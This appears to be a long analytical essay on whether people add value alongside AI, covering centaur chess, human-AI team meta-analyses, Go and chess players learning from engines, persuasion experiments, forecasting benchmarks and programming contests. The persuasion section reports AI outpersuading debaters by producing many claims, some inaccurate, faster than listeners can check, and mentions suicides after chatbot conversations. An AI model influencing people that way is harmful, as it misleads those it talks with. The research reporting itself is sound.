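In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could use computers. Kasparov called this Advanced Chess, and players later called such human–machine teams centaurs. Under the rules described in History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, each player had an hour per game. In the third and fourth games they could look up positions in a database of a million earlier games, and in the other four they could use engines.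 The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. According to ChessBase's *A history of cheating in chess (4)*, Topalov used the engine Fritz efficiently to defend himself.

Kasparov hoped that computers would let players risk bolder ideas. He said that in one game against Viswanathan Anand, a computer would have let him check every consequence of a daring pawn move in about five minutes. A chess columnist in The Independent called Kasparov's León match "utterly futile" and thought that the only decent chess came in a five-minute play-off without computers, which Kasparov won. The Independent reported that in the next León match, in 1999, Anand used the engine Hiarcs and beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1.

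Both sides in these matches had a person and a computer, so the results couldn't show whether the two together played better than a computer alone. The freestyle tournaments that began on the website Playchess in 2005 were a better test, because people, engines and teams of any kind could all enter. Two Hydra machines, one with 16 processors and one with 32, failed to get through the main section of the first tournament, although Hydra beat Michael Adams decisively that year. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) called their failure the shock of the event. One engine without a human partner did qualify, but ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that a grandmaster with a weaker computer then "completely outclassed" it.

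A team called ZackS won the Freestyle Chess Tournament and its $10,000 first prize. Onlookers assumed that the team included grandmasters, and there was a rumour that Kasparov was playing. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the players as two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with national ratings of 1685 and 1398. They had used three computers and beaten teams of strong grandmasters. Stephen and Cramton described how they won in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*.

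Kasparov later concluded that a weak player with a good method of working with computers could beat a strong player with a worse method. The tournament supports this, but a knockout has few games, so luck may have helped. According to ChessBase, though, Cramton reached the final of the eighth tournament under another name, so the first win was probably not luck alone.

Later tournaments give a less clear picture. A team running Hydra won the second (ChessBase, *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*), but that is evidence for human help only if a person sometimes overruled the machine. In June 2007, a 32-processor computer called Mission Control, playing alone, came first among the 112 participants in the sixth tournament's qualifying stage (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007), but it came only sixth in the ten-player final. Vasik Rajlich and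 his wife Iweta, an international master, won the tournament (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Vasik had written Rybka, the leading engine of the time, so some of his success may have come from knowing the program unusually well.

### When people stopped adding strength

Many accounts give a date for when human partners stopped being useful to chess engines. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, for example, puts it "sometime around 2013" and adds that Kasparov was still defending centaurs (human-computer teams) in 2017. It offers no data for the 2013 date, which is plausible, but I know of no match series that establishes it.

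Establishing a date would take many games. If a human partner adds 10 Elo points to an engine, the team should score 51.4% against the same engine playing alone. When four-fifths of the games are drawn, the two sides would have to play more than 900 before that lead exceeded the usual margin of error. The freestyle tournaments were far too short for this, and the teams also had different computers and engines.

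It is hard to tell from correspondence chess whether people still add anything to engines. Players have days for each move, and the international federation lets them use engines. At the top level, nearly every game now ends in a draw. If one player wins five games out of 100 and the other 95 are draws, that player scores 52.5%, a lead of only 17 Elo points. The draws may mean that people no longer add anything, or that both sides now play well enough to hold the draw, so that a person's good ideas no longer change the result.

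*AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who accept that in chess a person "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". They attribute this mainly to the limited speed of human thought. Correspondence chess counts against that explanation, since its players have plenty of time and still struggle to gain an advantage. Present evidence suggests that people could still help an engine in 2005 and probably in 2007, but that they add little or nothing today. The evidence does not establish more exactly when this changed.

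### Teams in other kinds of work

For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone screened 5,126 papers for experiments that had tested the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. Seventy-four papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, reported 106 such experiments. These gave 370 measurements of the effect of working together.

The study combined results from different tasks using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

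| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of person and machine | −0.23 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the machine was better alone | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people clearly did better with a machine's help than alone, but the teams did worse on average than the better partner working alone. Results differed significantly between decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks, in which they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Teams outperformed the better partner in creation tasks, but that gain rests on only 34 measurements and could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that creative work suits teams because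 the person can supply the idea and the machine can fill in the routine parts.

Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. The comparison also slightly undervalues teams, because the better partner is chosen after the scores are known, while an employer would have to choose in advance. The review left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where a team might be most valuable. Most of the machines came before the current language models, which are much better at many of these tasks. Teams lost most where the machine was already ahead, so better machines would probably make the average worse unless people also became better at using them.

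### Knowing when the machine is wrong

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the machine gave advice and a person made the final decision. Such a team can outperform the machine alone only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce.

Suppose a machine gets 900 cases out of 1,000 right. A careful reviewer corrects half of its 100 mistakes but also overrules 2% of its right answers. The team then gets

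900 − 18 + 50 = 932 cases right

A hastier reviewer also corrects half the mistakes, but overrules 10% of the right answers. That makes 90 right answers wrong, and the team's total falls to 860, which is worse than the machine would have done alone. Because there are nine right answers for every wrong one, even a modest rate of false alarms can outweigh the corrections.

If the machine improves to 990 right answers out of 1,000 and the careful reviewer works exactly as before, the reviewer corrects 5 mistakes but spoils about 20 right answers. The team then gets about 975 right, 15 fewer than the machine would alone. At these rates, the reviewer does more harm than good once the machine's accuracy passes about 96%. A reviewer who knew how good the machine had become could avoid the loss by overruling it much less often, but would then have little to do.

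Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows both outcomes. People judged hotel reviews and classified pictures of birds, using the same interface and a machine that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, the team scored the same as if a person's answer had replaced the machine's on 22% of the reviews, chosen at random, so people evidently had little idea when to overrule it. With the birds, the machine was wrong in 27 cases out of 100 and the team in only 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of its mistakes.

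Designers often try to help people judge a machine's advice by showing how confident it is or explaining its answer. Neither made a significant difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues think it would be better to give the person and the machine the parts of the job each does best, but only three of the experiments divided the work in advance. The average result of those three was positive but far too uncertain to show whether this works better.

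Medicine offers examples of both arrangements. In a Stanford-led experiment reported in 2024, fifty doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, whose further results appeared in 2025, divided the work instead. Software rated the risk of each scan, then sent the riskiest to two radiologists and most of the others to one. This found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% less reading. The trial is good evidence that the software helped the radiologists, but it had no group screened by software alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added.

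### What Go players learned

People can also study a machine and then play without it. Go gives the clearest evidence, because professionals left records of millions of moves from before and after machines overtook them.

In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Shin, Kim and Kim examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players between 2014 and 2020. For each position, they had the Go program Leela Zero choose a move and estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the player's actual move. On average, the estimate was 3.52 percentage points lower after the player's move.

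AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 hardly narrowed this gap. Players could see its moves but had to guess the reasons for them. The gap began to shrink markedly only after October 2017, when Leela Zero became freely available. Players could now enter any position and see the program's candidate moves, its estimate for each, and its predicted continuation of the game. They improved in roughly their first 50 moves of each game but not in later moves, where positions differ more from game to game.

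Korean men have to do military service, which gave the researchers a comparison group. Conscripts had little access to Go programs, and their play did not improve in the same way. This is evidence that the programs caused the improvement, though conscripts also played at most one tournament a month and had less time for practice of any kind. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people need to see a machine's reasoning to learn from it, but players may simply have needed a program they could consult as often as they liked.

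In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021, using KataGo to evaluate the first 60 moves of each game. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose after 2016. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points each in KataGo's estimate of the player's chance of winning. Since a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, that would add up to about 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved.

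The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen before. Such moves used to be about 0.6 points worse than others, but after 2016 they were only about 0.1 points worse, perhaps because players could test their ideas on a program beforehand. Players also began leaving familiar sequences earlier.

Memorising the machine's moves cannot explain all of the players' improvement. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. So did moves after the twentieth, when 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before. However, KataGo rated the moves of people who had trained with similar programs, so some of the gain may reflect preferences they picked up from those programs. Most of the gain is probably real, because KataGo is so much stronger than people, but its trouble with surrounded rings of stones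 shows that its ratings can be wrong.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) analysed 749,190 moves in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* and also found fewer and smaller errors. Younger players improved more than older ones, and weaker professionals more than stronger ones.

Players have also become more alike. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied the standard patterns played in the corners at the start of a game, counting the first eight alternating moves in each corner. The pattern that became the most popular had almost never appeared before 2017, but it soon accounted for 18.7% of those played. The share of the four most common patterns rose from between 8 and 13% to as much as 37%. A standard measure of concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20. The change was greatest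 among the best players, perhaps because they were the most able to work out why an unexplained move was good.

Go players try new moves earlier in the game but choose from a smaller set of corner patterns. This makes their openings better on average, but it may make people worse at checking the machines. If everyone learns from programs with the same blind spot, fewer people will play the kind of game that exposes it.

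### What chess players learned

The best chess players gained less. In an early report, *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalic and Vaci (2024) analysed 2.8 million decisions and described two substantial improvements, one after personal computers and the internet spread in the late 1990s and the other after neural-network engines arrived in the late 2010s.

The second improvement did not appear in the full study. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) analysed 11.6 million decisions from tournament games between 1985 and 2021. They followed each year's 20 highest-rated players, as well as the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65. They used Stockfish 16 to evaluate the moves, leaving out the first ten, which players often know by heart, and any after the sixtieth.

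The top 20 chess players improved gradually from the mid-1990s. The share of their moves that matched the engine's first choice rose by only about 2% up to 2010. An earlier study of world champions and their opponents had found a rise of over 8%, but it covered far fewer players. The best juniors improved suddenly around 1999. They were still learning the game when strong engines and large collections of games became easy to get.

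Neural-network engines had no visible effect on how accurately the top players played. Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and began to give up pieces more readily for long-term advantages. He went 125 games without losing, but measured by Stockfish, he had played slightly better around 2012 and 2013. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that older engines were already so far ahead of people that players had little more to learn from stronger ones. Top players' accuracy even fell in 2020 and 2021, possibly because of the pandemic and shorter time limits.

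It is hard to know how much of the earlier improvement came from engines. The accuracy of the top 20 correlated closely with engine strength, but it would also correlate with anything else that rose steadily over those years, such as internet access. Research on the 1980s gives better evidence. West German players, who could easily get chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who could not. The computers helped only players who were weaker than the computers themselves.

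### Human gains and engine gains

Engines improved much faster than the people who learned from them. Between 2006 and 2020, the best engine's rating in Grace's data rose by 656 points, while the highest human rating rose by only 31. The 31-point rise understates how much people learned, because ratings are relative, and if every grandmaster improves equally, nobody's rating goes up. But the small rise in the players' accuracy suggests the true gain was modest.

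In Go, Bilalić and colleagues rate the best program before DeepMind's at about 2000 and the best human at almost 4000. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo, a rating of 5185 and says that no person has exceeded 3900. Under the Elo formula, a person rated 3900 would score very roughly one point in 1,600 games against AlphaGo Zero. After almost nine years of training with freely available programs, Shin Jin-seo still regarded an even game as hopeless.

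People may still be able to learn some of the ideas that machines use. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looks for ideas that only machines use now but that people could use too. Its best-known example of a machine-only idea is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, which astonished the commentators. Learning such ideas would improve human play further, but whoever extracts them could also keep improving the machine.

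Learning from a machine should also make people better at judging its advice, and so more useful partners. But reviewing its answers quickly gets harder as the machine improves. If the machine is right 90% of the time, a reviewer raises accuracy only if the share of its wrong answers they correct is more than nine times the share of its right answers they spoil. At 99%, the ratio must be more than 99. The chess and Go players improved far more slowly than that.

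How long people remain useful therefore depends on what information they have that the machine lacks. In arithmetic, people had to enter the numbers and start each operation, and human-machine teams lasted about sixty years. In chess, the engine has the same information about the board as its human partner, and the partner's advantage seems to have shrunk within a decade or two of the León match. A cashier who knows that a price label is wrong can correct even a perfect cash register, but only until someone enters the same information into the register.

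## Forecasting and persuasion

A chess position contains everything a player needs to find the best move, so the side that calculates more has a large advantage. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that few real-world tasks are like this. They attribute people's losses at chess to slow thinking but consider speed irrelevant to most other work. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people automate the fast part with a narrow tool and stay in charge of the rest.

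### Irreducible error and two predictions

On many other tasks, they think trained people already perform about as well as anything could, because most of the remaining error is irreducible. No predictor can remove this error, either because the outcome is partly random, like the toss of a fair coin, or because the information needed to predict it doesn't exist.

Irreducible error is often hard to tell from ignorance. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes two examples from Narayanan and Kapoor. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements resolved the doubt. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, observation is much less likely to resolve the doubt, because the war would depend on events that haven't happened yet.

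Knowledge can also be missing because nobody has done the experiment. Finding out whether a drug works or how people respond to an economic policy requires trying it on people, and even an AI that thought a thousand times faster than a doctor would have to wait for the results. Narayanan and Kapoor think that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers rapidly multiply such trials.

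They predict from this that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. This applies particularly to teams of people, and especially to people with simple automated tools. They leave open how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as impatience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting (giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen).

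*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that people can't judge how random the world is from the limits of their own understanding. Its best example is predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy had stuck at about 40% until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Before then, someone could easily have mistaken 40% for the ceiling. However, research groups had produced the earlier results with their own software, so the example compares old methods with a new one more than people with a machine.

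### The persuasion experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of the persuasion prediction. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with either a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

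The researchers tried hard to find good human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth. They recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions, and let them choose the ten proposals. They also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. Every group except the random members of the public competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned about £8 more per conversation, with the amount depending on how close they came to matching the AI.

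| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice of the proposals | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 8 hours' paid research, 1½ hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

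The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control chat did, 1.5 times the effect of the best group of people. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a person.

Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims than before, but their results improved by only 1 point, which could be chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

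The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' message length and pace. The debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Under the new limits, the AI made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims predicted this less well, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was wrong. An AI that can produce claims much faster than a listener can check them therefore has an advantage even when some of them are false.

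The fourth experiment measured donations as well as opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These experiments do not match the prediction as worded. People lose nothing by telling a researcher they have changed their minds, and very little by giving away part of an unexpected pound. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test in which people gave £20 to charity, because people often donate willingly. The human persuaders also worked alone and without tools. A proper test would have to involve persuading people to do something that clearly harmed them, which an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve. *AI is Not Normal Technology* instead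 cites suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. These cases are much closer to what the prediction describes, but they can't show whether a human persuader would have had less influence.

The experiments weaken the reason for the prediction. If trained people were close to the limit of persuasion, an AI should not have moved opinions 50% further than champion debaters did. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the AI was no more persuasive than a coached debater at the same length and pace. But then the AI's advantage came from speed, which they had expected to be irrelevant to this task. People were slow partly because the chat software stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign office might come closer to the AI with a good stock of prepared paragraphs, which would count as a simple tool.

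Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

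### How to score a forecast

In July 2026 users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 15% chance that an AI would win its summer tournament, as Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI did win. The usual measure of error for such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecast therefore scored

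(0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225

Lower scores are better. If no AI had won, the same forecast would have scored 0.0225. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance always scores 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes as the score of an unskilled predictor.

One bad score does not show that the forecast was a poor one, since events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven. Suppose that 15% was exactly right. A forecaster who said so would expect an average score of

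0.15 × 0.7225 + 0.85 × 0.0225 = 0.1275

No other answer has a better average. Saying 0% would average 0.15 and saying 50% would average 0.25, so forecasters do best by giving the probability they believe. The remaining 0.1275 is irreducible error. This error is largest for an event with a 50% chance, where even a perfect forecaster averages 0.25. Outside textbook cases, nobody knows the true probability, so nobody can tell from a score how much of the error was avoidable.

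Scores also depend on the questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) explains why a Brier score needs to be compared with the base rate, which is how often such events happen. If a tenth of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 10% every time will score 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual events.

### AI against the best forecasters

Researchers call the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

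ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from regularly updated data such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025 superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the performance of several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. On the market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

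"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the measured one would appear by chance about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure is about 15%, which makes it more plausible that a real difference exists and the test has too few questions to detect it.

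The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute estimates how they would have done on later ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have shown that teams consistently do better than individuals. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is strong here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. The institute plans to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

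Good Judgment also suspects some AI systems of copying market prices. On market questions, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. None reliably beat the market price they had been given, and 442 did worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The prices may be about as accurate as any forecast could be, or most entrants may start from the price and make it slightly less accurate.

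Metaculus has compared AI with people more directly by giving a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems the same questions before anyone knew the answers. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), which summarizes the results, lists four such contests. A score of 0 would mean the teams tied, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Quarter | AI team's score | 95% confidence interval |
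|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

This is the best evidence for the forecasting prediction, because it used teams and questions about the future. Many claims of AI victory rely on past questions, whose answers the AI may already have seen. But the last of these contests was over a year ago, and AI has improved a lot since. In February Metaculus (2026) said its professionals still led and projected that AI models would pass them by mid-2027. That projection was for ordinary models with a standard prompt. Metaculus estimates that good forecasting software built around a model is worth about nine months of progress.

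In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions, people came first and second and an AI built by the company Preseen came third. An AI won the summer Cup on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth. With so few questions, luck has a large effect on the top places. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen compares such results to exhibition matches, though he now thinks that AI is close to the best human forecasters.

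He puts this down mainly to speed. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He now considers judgement less important in forecasting than he used to, because people often use it in place of analysis that would be too difficult or slow. As with persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have underestimated how much work people leave undone because they are slow.

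AI did even better against people in a test of business forecasting. For *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a working draft, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked AI models, 346 managers and three investors with business degrees to predict which of 30 American technology projects still raising money on Kickstarter would raise more. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put 79% of the pairs of projects in the right order, and the best person about 60%. Neither averaging many people's answers nor combining people with AI beat the best model alone. The sample was small, and the researchers picked out the best model after the results were in, but several other models also did much better than any of the people. The managers had experience of judging business alternatives but were not trained forecasters, so the result has little bearing on the prediction about elections and wars.

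The forecasting prediction has therefore held up so far, although *AI is Not Normal Technology* said it was already being falsified. AI has roughly caught up with the best individuals on ordinary questions. Nobody has shown that it beats a current team of professionals at geopolitics, and matching one would fit the prediction quite well. AI also seems weaker at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts who spoke to Alexander for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought it was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

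The condition about tools may soon make the prediction hard to test. Top forecasters already use AI for research. If an AI forecaster counts as a simple automated tool, people can always match it by copying its answer, so AI can never "outperform" them, however good it becomes.

### How much room is left

If the best people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, AI should level off soon after reaching them. The main evidence that the limit is this close is a 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues, which Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. They compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. For American football, the model used only which team was at home and how many games each had won, and the markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than the model's. For film box-office takings, the model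 used the number of screens and Google searches, and the markets did about 6% better. Since the knowledge of thousands of bettors improved the forecasts so little, perhaps not much else could improve them.

Alexander replies that the gain looks small only because any improvement in predicting football looks small. Adding the teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home helped just twice as much as switching from the resulting model to the market. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so most games are close to a coin toss. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. In those games, the simple model was typically wrong by 13.5 points and two betting markets by 13.0 and 13.2, so the markets' advantage was still slight.

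Alexander's better argument is that world events are easier to predict than football. The markets in the football study beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13 on world events. This shows that the limit on predicting football does not apply to geopolitics, but it exaggerates the forecasters' skill. If a fifth of the events in a set happen, a constant forecast of 20% scores 0.16, which already beats the 50% forecast by 0.09. The comparison also does not show how much of the professionals' remaining error anyone could remove.

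Alexander estimates this using a scale on which an average person scores about 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He puts Samotsvety, a team with an exceptional record, at up to 50. He then derives possible limits for AI by assuming that the best possible AI would improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before it. To illustrate each limit, he asks what probability the AI would have given, on average, to an event that happened after a market gave it a 50% chance.

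| The AI's gain over people would equal | Limit on the scale | Average probability given |
|---|---|---|
| The markets' gain over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety's gain over other superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess engines' gain over grandmasters | 85 | 62% |

The room left would then be 4 to 12 percentage points on an even question. That is more useful than it sounds. Take 100 events to which the market gives 50%. Suppose a better forecaster gives half of them 64% and the other half 36%, and is right about both groups. Then 32 events from the first group and 18 from the second will happen, and the average probability for those 50 events is

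(32 × 64% + 18 × 36%) / 50 ≈ 54%

So a forecaster could average 54% by sorting events that look like coin tosses into likely and unlikely ones. To average 62%, the forecaster would have to give the likely events about 75% and the unlikely ones about 25%, and anyone who could do that would make a lot of money from the market.

Much of the calculation is guesswork, as Alexander says. He roughly estimated some of the reference points with help from an AI. Samotsvety's 50 relies on the team's own account of its record, and one reviewer thought 40 was more realistic. The scale is also logarithmic, so equal steps on it are not equal gains in accuracy. Most importantly, the next advance in forecasting need not be the same size as an earlier one.

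The chess estimate contains the most guesses. Alexander assumes that engines can now give the best players a head start worth 2.4 pawns, and rounds this up to 3 to allow for further progress. He estimates that three pawns are worth about three times the difference between a world champion and an average grandmaster, and applies the same multiple to the difference between Samotsvety, which scores 50, and ordinary professionals, who score 35. That comes to 45 points. Adding it to the professionals' score gives 80 and adding it to Samotsvety's gives 95, so his figure of 85 is only rough. The number of pawns is also uncertain, since Leela beat Nakamura at blitz while playing without a rook, which is worth five pawns.

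Even if the figures were perfect, chess would be a poor guide to this question. Nothing in a chess game is random, so every mistake is avoidable and a better player can always gain by making fewer of them. Alexander and Reeves disagree about whether the same is true of most forecasting errors. The chess estimate shows how much room for improvement there would be if forecasting were like chess, a comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

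Profits from prediction markets are more direct evidence that some avoidable error remains. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the market Kalshi, and that the company FutureSearch had gained 6% on $100,000 since June. However, successful traders attract more attention than unsuccessful ones. Alexander also points out that an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, so it can earn far more than a person without being more accurate on any one question.

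Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%, and expects the answer to be fairly clear within two years. A large and lasting lead over teams of professionals would refute the forecasting prediction. If AI levelled off near the human level, the result would be harder to interpret. The cause might be irreducible error, or it might be a limit of current systems, which learn largely from what people have written and use many of the same news reports as human forecasters.

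## Mathematics, programming and research

A programmer can often find out within minutes whether an answer is right, while a forecaster has to wait for events. Mathematics and programming resemble chess in this way, but they have no list of legal moves, and a single problem may take anywhere from an hour to a career. In research, choosing the problem is also part of the work. AI systems have overtaken the best people at contest problems much faster than they did at chess, but people still do better in trials of open-ended research.

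### Contests

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems with full proofs. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI worked in ordinary language within the students' time limits. Each scored 35, the minimum for gold, while five students scored 42. The Olympiad's markers graded Google DeepMind's answers. OpenAI chose three former medallists to grade its answers, but it published the proofs so that anyone could check them.

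Programming contests depend less on the markers, because a computer runs each entry on hidden test data.

| Contest | AI system | Best person or team |
|---|---|---|
| Informatics Olympiad 2024 (school students) | 49th percentile | First |
| Informatics Olympiad 2025 | Sixth | First to fifth |
| ICPC final 2025 (university teams) | 12 of 12 problems | 11 |
| AtCoder final 2025, heuristic | Second | First |
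| AtCoder final 2026, heuristic | First, by a wide margin | Second |
| AtCoder final 2026, algorithm | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |

At the ICPC, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved eleven problems, as many as the best human team, and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

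A single win can also mislead, as Deep Blue's did. In December 2025 an agent (a program that carries out a task by itself in many steps) from the Japanese company Sakana AI beat all 804 people in a four-hour AtCoder contest. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that the agent's overall record was equivalent to only about 66th place among active users, and that it had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests.

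The AtCoder World Tour Finals are stronger evidence because twelve of the world's best programmers take part. In the heuristic division, they compete for the best score on a problem too complex for anyone to solve perfectly. Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won this division in 2025 after OpenAI's entry had led for most of the ten hours. The algorithm division requires exact solutions, and OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to enter.

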